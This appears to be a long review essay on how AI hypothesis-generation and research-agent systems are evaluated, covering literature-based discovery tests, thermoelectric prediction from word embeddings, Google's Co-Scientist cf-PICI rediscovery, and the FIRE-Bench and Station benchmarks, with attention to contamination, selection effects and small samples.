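Critics object first to how few discoveries are used as tests. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, collected the discoveries that developers had reused for replication and found seven. All came from Swanson, working alone or with Smalheiser. They included links between magnesium and migraine, and between oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease. Their reuse as tests doesn't establish that all seven are true.

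With so few targets, an accident can decide the result. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015) point out in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* that a program may miss a link because it misreads one multi-word term, and they consider it unclear how such a failure relates to the program's general ability to produce useful hypotheses. Passing isn't very informative either. *Large-Scale Validation of Hypothesis Generation Systems via Candidate Ranking* (2018) observes that replication efforts always recover some of the known findings, so recovering some cannot distinguish a good program from a poor one.

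Developers also know the answers when they choose their settings. Gordon and Lindsay used only publications from 1983 to 1985 when they looked for the fish oil link. Other developers restrict a program's suggestions to the kinds of term they want as answers, such as chemicals and drugs. These choices can change the result a lot. In *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, fish oil ranked between 45th and 141st among the suggestions for Raynaud's, depending on the ranking rule and the filters. As with BACON, only someone who already knows the answer can tell which settings work best.

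Some tests reveal even more of the answer by using "closed" discovery, in which the program receives both A and C and has to find the terms that connect them. In its closed experiment, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* supplied "Raynaud's disease" as the starting point and "fish oil" as the target. A program used this way can help explain a link, but only one that a person already suspects. "Open" discovery, in which the program receives only one end of the link, is closer to the situation of a researcher who doesn't know the answer.

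A program can even reach the right pair by a meaningless route. At one stage, Preiss and Stevenson's program linked Raynaud's disease to fish oil through the terms "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A test that checks only the final pair would count this as a success. When Preiss and Stevenson filtered out irrelevant kinds of term, the program found no direct connecting term and failed the test, although its method had become more sensible. It recovered a plausible connection only when they allowed chains with two connecting terms, such as blood viscosity followed by pentoxifylline, a drug used to treat Raynaud's.

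The most serious problem is that the test doesn't count the wrong links a program proposes alongside the right one. There are many of these because, as Wren explains, a few terms are connected to almost everything ("blood" appeared in 17.5% of the 12.9 million records he analysed). Even a rare term usually shares a paper with at least one of them, which links it indirectly to most of the literature. A program that proposes nearly everything can therefore easily propose fish oil for Raynaud's, but ranking it above the rest is difficult. When Wren ranked all the terms related to Raynaud's by the number of connections they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. His own measure, which favours more specific connections, put it 1,512th. His records ran to 2003 and his list included known links, so this was not a strict replication of Swanson's discovery, but it shows that a doctor might have to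 read over a thousand suggestions before reaching fish oil.

Wren argued that judging a program by whether it reproduces Swanson's studies assumes that Swanson had found the correct way to identify relevant links, so he did not conclude that his method was poor. A program might rank fish oil low because it has found better candidates, and it would then score worse on the test.

One remedy is to collect more targets. *LION LBD*, which presents a discovery system for cancer biology, describes Swanson's set as limited in size and somewhat dated, and picks 50 candidate discoveries from journal articles published between 2006 and 2016. This makes the test harder to tune for, but every target is still a published success, so the test still leaves out false leads.

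### The time-sliced test

In a time-sliced test, the tester gives a program all the literature up to a cutoff date, then compares the links it proposes with those that appear in later papers. The tester doesn't have to choose individual discoveries. Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt set out this method for literature-based discovery in 2009.

The score usually has two parts. Precision at rank k is the share of the program's top k suggestions that appear in later papers. Recall at rank k is the share of new links in later papers that the program included in its top k.

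Suppose a program ranks 100 substances that no paper has yet linked to a disease. Over the next five years, papers link 8 of the 100 to it, and 3 of those 8 are in the program's top ten. Precision at 10 is 3/10, or 30%, and recall at 10 is 3/8, or 37.5%. A random ranking would average 8% precision. If the top 20 contains 4 of the 8, precision at 20 falls to 20% and recall rises to 50%.

Unlike replication, this test penalizes a program for proposing too many links. Preiss and Stevenson ran their program on the medical literature up to the end of 2005 and compared its output with 1,193,495 new links from papers published between 2006 and 2015. They did not rank the suggestions, so they calculated precision and recall for the whole output.

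| Filtering | Links proposed | Found in later papers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging synonyms only | 1,049,250,170 | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44.10% |
| Best filter | 131,199,050 | 213,193 | 0.16% | 17.86% |

Even with the best filter, only about one suggestion in 600 appeared in a later paper. Preiss and Stevenson say this may understate the program's quality, because some of the other suggestions may be true but still undiscovered, and others may be so obvious that nobody would publish them.

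The first of these reasons points to the main flaw in the test. It treats the absence of a paper as a wrong answer and the presence of a paper as a right one. Suppose that we could somehow find out which of the ten top-ranked substances in the earlier example really work:

| | Works | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers link it to the disease | 2 | 1 |
| No later paper does | 2 | 5 |

Four of the ten substances work, but precision at 10 is 30%, and one of the three hits doesn't work. If a charity had paid for trials of all ten and researchers had published every result, precision would have been 100%, even though the program's list would be the same and only four would work.

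A published failure can count as a hit because some answer keys record only whether two terms appear together. The study that found no benefit from fish oil in mixed cryoglobulinemia would link "fish oil" and "Raynaud's" in such a key, just as the 1989 trial would. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas warn that such keys are large and noisy, and favour programs that propose many links. They prefer keys built from statements that software extracts from the text, such as "X treats Y". This removes many accidental pairs. But a link still can't enter the key until someone studies it and publishes on it, and that depends on what is fashionable, what funders will pay for and which materials are cheap or safe to handle, as well as on what is true.

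A program can therefore raise its score by predicting what scientists will do. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) gave models information about how expertise is distributed among scientists, in addition to the content of the research. This improved the models' predictions of future discoveries by up to 400%, especially where the relevant literature was sparse. Sourati and Evans say the models succeed by predicting what scientists will predict and which scientists will do so.

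Where the experts are affects who is likely to notice and publish a result, but not whether a drug works or a material conducts electricity. Scientists tend to pursue ideas for good reasons, so predicting their choices probably gives some information about which ideas are true. But a 400% improvement from knowing where the experts are makes it hard to treat a time-sliced score as a measure of truth.

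Sourati and Evans also built models to look for promising hypotheses that people would be unlikely to consider. The University of Chicago's *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows* calls these "alien" hypotheses, which scientists might not reach until the distant future, if at all. If such a model works as intended, it will do badly on a time-sliced test even if all its hypotheses are true.

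### Predicting thermoelectric materials

Thermoelectric materials turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, tried to predict new ones from the text of scientific abstracts. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts and trained a program on the 1.5 million about inorganic materials to predict which words appear near each other. In the process, the program assigned each word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Tshitoyan and colleagues then looked for materials whose embeddings were close to that of "thermoelectric" but which had never appeared in the same abstract as that word.

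This is a looser version of Swanson's method. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄, for instance, was likely to appear near "chalcogenide" (a class of compounds), "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also associated with thermoelectrics. These words serve as B, but the program's output doesn't include how they connect the compound to thermoelectrics.

Tshitoyan and colleagues evaluated their predictions in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first was a time-sliced test, in which they trained the program separately on the literature available at 18 cutoff dates from 2001 to 2018, and each time took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet reported as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to have studied one of these as a randomly chosen unstudied material. That baseline is fairly weak, because a random material may be one that no specialist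 would consider. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. The top-ranked materials were only three times as likely to be studied as random materials calculated to have one.

The program's top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which researchers reported in 2012 and which became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two others, ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄, as good thermoelectrics about eight or nine years after the prediction. Nobody had studied the remaining two, HgZnTe and SmInO₃, which contain toxic or expensive elements. The test counts these two as failures, although nobody knew whether they were good thermoelectrics.

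The second kind of evaluation used the materials' properties. Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked 7,663 unstudied candidates and looked up their power factors, an important part of thermoelectric performance, in a database of quantum-mechanical calculations. The top ten averaged 40.8 units, against 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This result doesn't depend on what researchers later chose to study, so it is better evidence that the program had found promising materials. But the power factors were calculated, not measured, and the top average covers only ten materials.

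They also compared the program's ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. The rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings agree perfectly and about zero when they are unrelated, was 59% for the power factor and 52% for zT, the overall measure of thermoelectric performance. The calculated power factors had a correlation of only 31% with the measured ones. The program's result is impressive given that its only input was abstracts. However, the measurements came from a 2013 review and the abstracts ran to 2018, so the abstracts may well have included reports of how well some of these materials performed. The comparison is evidence that the text contains information about performance, but not that the program can predict the performance of untested materials.

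Tshitoyan and colleagues did not make or measure any of their new candidates. In a manual search, they found that researchers had already studied 48 of the program's first 150 predicted materials as thermoelectrics, in papers missing from the collection. Like the time-sliced results, these count in the program's favour, because it picked materials that specialists also thought worth studying. But they also mean that almost a third of its supposedly new ideas were not new. Anubhav Jain, a co-author, told Berkeley Lab that the method can find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far", but the time-sliced test can show only that people later studied them.

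### How many predictions held up

There seems to be no study of whether programs that are better at recovering Swanson's links also propose more new links that hold up in a laboratory or clinic. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the field's predictions have been tested, either. The available evidence is a small number of cases.

The fish oil link is the best documented. One small trial supported it for primary Raynaud's, and one study found no effect in a related condition. Bekhuis reports that clinical researchers have validated much of Swanson's other work, but doesn't give a success rate. Later programs have mostly stopped before testing in patients. Marc Weeber and colleagues, for example, used their system to look for new uses of thalidomide and found support for four, including chronic hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis. That support came from published papers, not from giving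 the drug to patients with those diseases.

King was still concerned about this gap between proposing and testing in his 2026 review. He considers literature-based discovery particularly suitable for machines because it requires combining more papers than any person can read. But his classic example is Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, proposed 40 years earlier. He also repeats that the literature can supply candidate hypotheses, but only experiments can establish which are correct.

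Even a complete list of the tested predictions would be hard to interpret, because people decide which ones to test. Bekhuis notes that developers without another criterion have to wait for "empiricists who happen to find the results interesting". They will presumably choose suggestions that already look plausible to them. If a program proposes 1,000 links and a doctor tests the most sensible one, a good result is as much evidence of the doctor's judgement as of the program's ability, and it provides no evidence about the other 999 links.

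## Google's AI co-scientist and the bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

A time-sliced test requires waiting for researchers to publish. A laboratory that has finished a study but not yet published it can test a model right away, because it knows the answer and no model can have had access to it. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who study bacteria at Imperial College London, tested Google's Co-Scientist research system this way with one of their own results. They reported in 2025 that its top-ranked hypothesis matched an explanation that had taken them years to find.

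### How cf-PICIs spread

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a head, or capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches only to some bacteria and so determines which ones the phage can infect. Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are stretches of DNA that lie dormant in a bacterium's chromosome until certain phages infect the cell. They then copy themselves and use parts of the phage to travel to other cells. Capsid-forming PICIs, or cf-PICIs, pack their DNA into small heads that they make themselves, but they have no tails of their own.

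Penadés's group found cf-PICIs in many bacterial species but could not explain how they got there, since a phage's tail usually limits it to a narrow range of hosts. In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés blamed his unquestioned assumption that the particles leaving an infected cell already had tails. When a cf-PICI in *Klebsiella* copied and packed its DNA but failed to move to other cells, the group thought those cells lacked the right receptor.

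The explanation came from a strain of *E. coli* with about six dormant phages in its chromosome. A student deleted the phages one at a time and found that, without one of them, the island still became active but no longer moved. The group realised that one phage could activate the island while another supplied the tails. When the cell bursts, it releases heads without tails, which pick up loose tails from various phages outside the cell. The same head can therefore enter different species, depending on its tail.

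### What the researchers asked, and what came back

Co-Scientist is a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 language model. According to a 2025 feature in *Nature*, a user describes a goal and a desired format in a few sentences, and can add background such as relevant papers. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise, combine and rank them. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery that took humans a decade* explains that hypotheses compete in a tournament and, as in chess, each one's rating depends on its wins and losses. A high rank reflects the system's own assessments, which are not the same as evidence that a hypothesis is true.

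Costa first asked the system about conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. In 70 years, nobody had worked out how the process starts. The system returned five hypotheses, and Costa realised that checking even the best of them would take months. Penadés suggested asking about cf-PICIs instead, because the group already knew the answer.

The group asked how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species and supplied some background on them, but not the new manuscript. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a 2026 microbiology blog post summarising the group's paper on the test, says all of this background was already public. The background included a paper the group had published in 2023, according to a *New Scientist* passage that a reader quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025).

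In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) assess the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages, which widens the range of bacteria the cf-PICIs can enter. The system also pointed to two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the group already knew control which tails a head can bind. It also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation. Penadés said the group had never considered one of the other four hypotheses and had begun working on it.

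A top rank is better evidence than a correct answer somewhere in a long list.

### What an unpublished answer rules out

The answer existed only in the laboratory's own files, so testers did not have to trust the model's knowledge cutoff, as they would with a published finding. The group wanted to patent particles that could carry DNA into a chosen range of bacteria, and Costa said they could not discuss the work publicly until they had filed. Penadés was so surprised by the result that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

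Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* lists "private documents submitted manually" among the system's sources. This could refer to papers someone uploaded, and it doesn't contradict the statement that the background was public. But it makes the full prompt important evidence, because a hint in an uploaded document would matter as much as a leak in the training data.

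Testing an AI on an unpublished result, as mathematicians have also done with unpublished questions, is a better safeguard than any cutoff date against the AI remembering the answer. It doesn't remove hindsight selection, because Penadés and Costa chose a result that nobody outside their group had heard of but that they already knew was right and important enough to send to a leading journal. *Cell* published both the experimental study and the account of the AI test in 2025, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

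### How much of the answer the background supplied

The 2023 paper had already described cf-PICIs as elements that make their own heads and take their tails from phages. Biologists had also known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter. With these two facts and the question, the argument is short:

1. A cf-PICI needs a phage's tail to enter a cell.
2. The tail determines which species it can enter.
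3. cf-PICIs of the same kind appear in many species.
4. So they probably use different tails.

The wording of the question supplies the third step, since it presents the movement of cf-PICIs between species as a fact that needs explaining. A researcher with only the raw data would first have to identify this as the puzzle, rather than conclude, for example, that the receiving cells in the *Klebsiella* experiment lacked a receptor.

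Penadés largely accepts this. He said in the interview that "everything was there" and that the system had only to connect the dots. But he said he had the same information for years and missed the answer because he knew too much about how phages normally behave. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the answer obvious. It is weaker as evidence of a general ability to discover, because a field usually has reasons for its assumptions. A system that ignores them will sometimes find what specialists have missed and sometimes propose ideas they are right to dismiss. The suggestion about conjugation also came from ignoring such assumptions, and when Penadés gave the interview nobody knew whether it was right.

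The group gave the same information to seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental. According to the blog post, none of them produced the idea about heads and tails. This is the best reply to the claim that the prompt gave the answer away, because if it had, at least some of these systems should have found it. But the comparison doesn't show why Co-Scientist succeeded. Co-Scientist worked on the problem for days and the others for minutes, so its advantage may have come from the arrangement of agents, the extra computing, or luck in a single run.

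### How closely the hypothesis matched

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (*Nature*, 2026), Google's paper on the system, says that the hypothesis "precisely matched" the group's main discovery and that the system had only "minimal background information". Costa made a similar claim to the BBC, and Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) repeats his description of the hypothesis as "a mirror of the experimental results".

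Penadés said the system's final picture was right, but its output lacked many of the new concepts in the group's paper, including how and when a head and a foreign tail come together. When the group asked the system about this in a second round, he said, "the reply was crap". The group left this exchange out of its preprint.

The system reached the conclusion that follows from published facts, but it missed that tailless heads are released and join with tails outside the cell. This mechanism overturned his assumption and explains why the island in *Klebsiella* copied itself but did not transfer to other cells. It was also the part of the work that depended most on laboratory experiments.

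Whether the answer deserves full marks depends on how the tester words the reference finding. The answer fully matches "cf-PICIs use tails from different phages", but only about half of "cells release tailless heads, which acquire tails outside". According to the blog post, the outputs also read more like research directions than hypotheses. A direction is easier to match than a hypothesis because it rules out less. The people judging the match also already knew the mechanism, so they could easily fill in details that the system had left out.

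### One success in one trial

Gottweis and colleagues justify testing on a solved problem by pointing out that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate. That is a good reason to use a known answer, but it doesn't explain the choice of this one. Penadés said he would probably not have been interested if the conjugation hypotheses had not impressed Costa. He also called cf-PICIs "the perfect system to test", because all the pieces were already in the literature, and said that both Google and his group had been lucky. The test is therefore most informative about questions where the evidence is already in print but an assumption keeps researchers from the answer, and nobody knows what share of open questions are like that.

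Even for those questions, one success leaves the success rate very uncertain. For one success in one trial, the exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of rates that the result doesn't rule out by the usual standard, is 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because a system with that true success rate would still succeed in a single attempt 2.5% of the time, which is the conventional cut-off. Five successes in five trials would raise the lower end to 48%, and ten in ten to 69%.

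This calculation assumes that the trial would have become public whatever its result, but a striking success is much more likely to be publicized than a failure. Suppose ten laboratories each tried an unpublished result on a system that succeeds 20% of the time, and only the successes were reported. The chance of at least one reported success would be 89%. This is not a criticism of Penadés and Costa, who were open about how they picked their question.

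The case also provides little evidence about how often the system produces false leads. If one of the five hypotheses is right and nobody has tested the other four, the share that are right could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, since cf-PICIs might spread in several ways. Penadés said that all five made sense, but false leads also make sense at first. Testing the other four would tell us more about the system's judgment than the match did.

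Google responds to the worry about a single case by pointing to others. In its *Nature* paper, it calls the cf-PICI result "another demonstration" of what the system can do, alongside laboratory work on questions whose answers nobody knew.

### Questions without a known answer

Some accounts make this rediscovery sound like a successful prediction. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* says that Co-Scientist generated the cf-PICI hypothesis, "which was experimentally validated". The experiments were done before Co-Scientist generated the hypothesis, but a reader would naturally take this wording to mean that they came afterwards and confirmed it.

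Co-Scientist has made some genuine predictions. In one study, scientists asked it for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They selected candidates from its suggestions and tested them on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, where the candidates inhibited tumour activity. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the laboratory work also covered drug combinations.

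These experiments are better evidence of transfer than the cf-PICI match, because nobody knew the results in advance. But experts removed the suggestions they found unpromising, so the hit rate partly reflects their judgment, as in literature-based discovery. Slowing cancer cells in a dish is also easier than treating a patient. If many drugs of the same type would have slowed the same cells, a high hit rate would be weak evidence of skill in choosing them.

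The second study, published in *Advanced Science*, concerned liver fibrosis, the progressive scarring of the liver. The researchers asked which epigenomic mechanisms (chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence) a drug might target. Gary Peltz of Stanford University told PsyPost that they used a single "carefully prepared" prompt that specified the area of biology and the experimental method. People therefore chose the question here too, and narrowed it considerably before the system began.

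The system proposed three targets, and the researchers tested drugs against them on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the three classes of drug reduced the scarring, including one containing vorinostat, which doctors already use against cancer. With only three classes tested, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 99%. If 30% of the targets a specialist might reasonably suggest would have worked, someone picking three at random would get at least two right 22% of the time.

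Costa's conjugation question is the closest these laboratories have come to a prospective test. The system produced ranked hypotheses before anyone knew the answer, on a question that a specialist cared about. At the time of the interview, the group did not yet know whether the top hypothesis was right. A clear result would be informative either way, provided the group published a failure as prominently as a success.

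The laboratory results so far are compatible with transfer from rediscovery to new discovery, but they are too few and too heavily selected by people to establish it. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, takes a similar view of the wider field. She writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back to a revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". The system's poor second-round answer about cf-PICIs is a small example of the difficulty, since the group was asking it to revise a hypothesis. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns against treating a hypothesis that someone can test in the laboratory as if it were already a broader discovery.

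The group's comparison of eight systems, only one of which found the cf-PICI answer, could be the start of a more direct test of transfer. Researchers could give all eight the liver question, with the same prompt and similar computing time, and test every proposed target in the same organoids. This would show whether the system that made the rediscovery also did best on an open question. One rediscovery is too few to rank eight systems reliably, so researchers would also need more unpublished results. Laboratories have plenty of these, but each is usable only until it is published.

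## FIRE-Bench and Station: agents that rediscover machine-learning findings

The cf-PICI test was a single question, which Co-Scientist answered without doing any experiments. In machine learning, an experiment often consists only of running code, so an agent can carry out a whole study on a computer, and testers can set it dozens of studies and repeat each one. FIRE-Bench, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a core set of 30 such studies. Du and Chung set only three in October 2026, but gave their multi-agent system, Station, much more time on each.

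### From a paper to a question

FIRE-Bench uses a language model to break each paper into a tree of questions. The root is the paper's broadest question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is a single experiment with its dataset, method and measure of success. Wang and colleagues pick a leaf that produced one of the paper's main figures or tables. They give the agent the question one level above that leaf, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but withhold the experimental design and the conclusion.

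The choice of level is a compromise. An agent given the leaf would only have to replicate an experiment someone else had designed. If it were given the root question, such as whether language models show social biases, it might do a good study of some other bias, and the testers would have nothing to score it against.

One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper on how language models use long inputs. The agent has to find out how a model's accuracy in answering questions from a set of documents depends on where the relevant document appears. It decides how many documents to use, where to put the relevant one and how many questions to ask. The reference finding is that accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant document comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle.

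The agent does not have to suspect that position matters, because a person has already chosen that variable and put it in the question, as with BACON's columns. Some questions give away more. One is whether adding AI-written detail to simulated people systematically makes a simulated population less accurate. Another is what mechanisms cause a language model's errors to snowball, which presupposes that they do. All four agents averaged at least 58 out of 100 on both tasks, well above their overall averages. Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the simple experiments these tasks require, but the wording of the questions may also have helped.

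### Matching claims

To score a run, GPT-5.2 splits the agent's conclusion and the relevant passage of the paper into short claims that each assert one thing. It then checks whether each of the agent's claims follows from a claim in the paper. The matches give a precision (P, here the share of the agent's claims that match) and a recall (R, here the share of the paper's claims that the agent found). The final score, F1, is high only when both are high:

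F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the paper makes three claims about position: accuracy is high at the start, high at the end and lowest in the middle. An agent reports the first and third, along with two claims that are not in the paper. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 57%. Without the two extra claims, its F1 would be 80%, so they lower its score even if they are true.

Wang and colleagues report that the automated scoring agrees well with human judgment (F1 of 0.89). But their human annotators checked only whether the software had split the agents' conclusions into the right claims, not whether it had matched those claims to the paper correctly.

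One of their published examples suggests that even the first step can lose important information. An agent working on the *Lost in the Middle* task reported a "mild rebound" in accuracy when the relevant document came last. The software left the rebound out of its list of claims but included a recommendation to put key content first. The annotators counted the rebound and the recommendation as a match and gave the software a full score, although the rebound makes the accuracy curve U-shaped.

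The same run shows how a careful agent could lose marks. The agent tested 20 positions and found 53.4% accuracy for the first five, 42.7% for five in the middle and 45.1% for the last five. Its own statistical test showed that the difference between the middle and the end could easily have been chance. An agent that reported only a fall in accuracy after the start would have described these data accurately but missed part of the reference finding. Wang and colleagues list a conclusion of this kind among the agents' errors, saying that the agent failed to notice the slight recovery at the end.

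### Scores, and why agents failed

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times on each of the 30 core tasks, mostly in August 2025. The F1 figures below are averages of the scores from individual runs, so they are lower than F1 scores calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Agent | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
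| Codex (OpenAI) | GPT-5, medium effort | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands (open source) | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands (open source) | o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

These models were more than a year old by October 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence about current agents. Scores also varied widely between runs. On a task about whether models can tell that someone is testing them, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would give. Variation that large is another reason not to conclude much from one impressive run, such as the cf-PICI result.

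Wang and colleagues also traced wrong and missing claims to the stage of the research where the error began. A language model used the agent's log to propose an explanation for each error, and the researchers checked it. Most errors began in planning the study or drawing conclusions from it, and comparatively few in writing or running the code.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a task about whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of some races. In the original study, researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, added a single race label, and compared the predictions. Wang and colleagues say the agents consistently skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two of the four agents scored zero in all three runs.

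An appendix to the same paper describes a run that included the control the agents reportedly always missed. The agent removed the racial cues from 100 patients' notes, wrote five versions of each that differed only in the label, and found no significant difference in the predictions, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The experiment was limited because the agent could use only 182 of the model's 500 responses. The original finding may be right and the agent's sample too small, or the result may depend on the wording of the prompt. A score based on matching the paper can't show which explanation is correct.

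The agents did worse on ten further tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks. Codex averaged 30.2, OpenHands with o4-mini 23.4, and OpenHands with the newer GPT-5 13.3. Wang and colleagues did not run Claude Code on these tasks because of the cost. With GPT-5, OpenHands overran a 60-minute limit on three of the five neural-network tasks. The score therefore partly measures how well the software around a model manages its time, which is different from scientific ability.

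### Did the agents remember the papers?

If contamination were raising the scores, agents should do better on papers published before their model's knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues compared scores on papers from before and after the cutoff within three levels of difficulty, since the older papers might be easier, and found no consistent advantage for the older papers. For OpenHands with GPT-5, the average score on medium tasks fell from 44.5 before the cutoff to 23.1 after it, but on hard tasks it rose from 22.6 to 31.0.

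FIRE-Bench acknowledges that the check is coarse. Cutoff dates are approximate, nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained, and the groups are tiny. GPT-5 had only one easy task from after its cutoff. The comparison also covers only the two OpenHands agents, so it does not test whether memory helped Claude Code, which had the highest score.

Wang and colleagues add that even if an agent's model has seen the paper, the agent still has to write working code and base its conclusion on the output. This makes plain recitation less likely, but an agent that remembers a U-shaped curve knows to test both ends and the middle, and what to look for in noisy results. Wang and colleagues also did not block the agents from searching the web for the original papers, though they found no sign of this in the logs.

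### Correct findings that count as wrong

FIRE-Bench counts any claim that is not in the original paper as a false positive, even if it is true. To see how often this penalised reasonable answers, Wang and colleagues sorted the false positives into four groups. "Alternative" claims, which are plausible but not supported by the original results, made up between 4.5% and 10.9% of the false positives, depending on the agent. Given each agent's average precision, that is roughly 3% to 6% of all its claims, so accepting them would not have changed the scores much.

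This understates the problem, because a claim counts as "contradictory" even when the agent ran a sound experiment and got a different result from the original paper. Contradictory claims made up 42% to 71% of the false positives. Most are probably wrong, but confirming this would require rerunning the disputed experiments, and the benchmark paper does not report any reruns.

*TruthInsightBench* instead scores the evidence for a claim. Each of its 40 tasks gives an agent a neutral research goal and data from a published study, and the agent decides what to claim. A language model then judges each claim on 29 criteria, such as whether the agent ran a control, tried a different method of analysis or repeated the result on separate data. Agreement with the original study is worth at most 10 of a task's 100 points, so a well-supported negative result can score higher than a correct answer given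 without evidence.

Four agents running on the same DeepSeek model scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned 78% to 81% of the points for a traceable chain of evidence, but only 11% to 16% of those for controls and 9% to 14% of those for robustness (whether a result survives changes to the data or analysis). This agrees with Wang and colleagues' view that agents are worse at designing studies than at carrying them out. Because the two tests use such different scoring methods, together they support that conclusion better than either would alone.

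Scoring the evidence has its own problems, because a thoroughly documented claim can be false or trivial, and 45 of the 100 points for each claim are for documentation. The agents also earned 83% to 87% of the points for novelty, probably because it is easy to say something that is not already in the literature. The scores come from one run per task and a single AI judge. The test also still relies on successful studies. Its developers included a dataset only if they could derive at least two of the published study's main results from it, so no agent ever had to conclude that there was nothing to find.

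### What the filters leave out

Wang and colleagues searched three leading machine-learning conferences from 2024 and 2025 for papers that analyse how language models behave. Automated screening left about 50 candidates, and two of the researchers picked 30 by hand. Each paper had to use public data and models, have core experiments that run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and report a clear, non-trivial result in a figure or table.

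Each condition is sensible for a test that other people have to be able to repeat, but each also removes a part of research:

- Public data and models mean that no agent has to collect data, build an instrument or decide that the existing data are not good enough.
- The limit on computing removes studies in which a wrong choice costs weeks. Most agent runs took less than an hour, so an agent could afford to try things that a laboratory would have to think about first.
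- The demand for a clear result removes questions that turned out to be confused, effects that disappeared on closer inspection, and projects that a sensible researcher would have dropped.

The third is the survivor argument again, since every question was worth asking. Precision does count wrong conclusions, though, and about half of the best agent's claims did not match the paper.

Wang and colleagues would eventually like to use thousands of such tasks to train research agents. If they do, the same filters will shape what the agents learn to look for.

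### Station

Station gives agents less guidance about where to look. Six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, work in a simulated research community for 300 rounds. They choose their own directions, run experiments, message each other and publish papers for the others to read. At the end, another agent combines their results into a report of about 8,000 words.

Du and Chung added two features to stop agents from abandoning hard questions for easy ones. First, a supervisor agent makes the others stick to a proposed direction for at least 60 rounds. It is instructed to reject almost every early request to change direction. Second, each agent has to assess its own work every 50 rounds as if it were an outside expert.

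The three rediscovery tasks come from papers that ICLR, another leading conference, selected for oral presentation in 2025 and 2026. Du and Chung gave the agents each paper's main question and the necessary software, withheld the findings and turned off web access. Before running Station, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. An AI judge then counted how many of these the final report stated and supported with evidence.

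The first paper examines whether a neural network that learned to solve box-pushing puzzles by trial and error is planning ahead. The second examines whether a language model's outputs have "low-rank" structure, meaning that most of them can be reconstructed from a few underlying patterns. The third studies how recurrent neural networks, which read their inputs one at a time, remember earlier inputs.

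On average, Station recovered 62.7% of the parts. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%. AI Scientist-v2, which searches through a branching tree of experiments, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station. Station had already recovered 61.2% after the first 100 of its 300 rounds.

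Scores differ greatly between kinds of finding, which the average does not show. The last column below gives the highest score among the four comparison set-ups.

| Task | Kind of finding | Station | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Signs of a plan inside the network | 99.1% | 52.8% |
| Planning | How the plan forms and changes | 63.9% | 8.3% |
| Planning | Altering the plan by altering the network | 60.5% | 0% |
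| Low-rank outputs | The structure exists | 100% | 97.2% |
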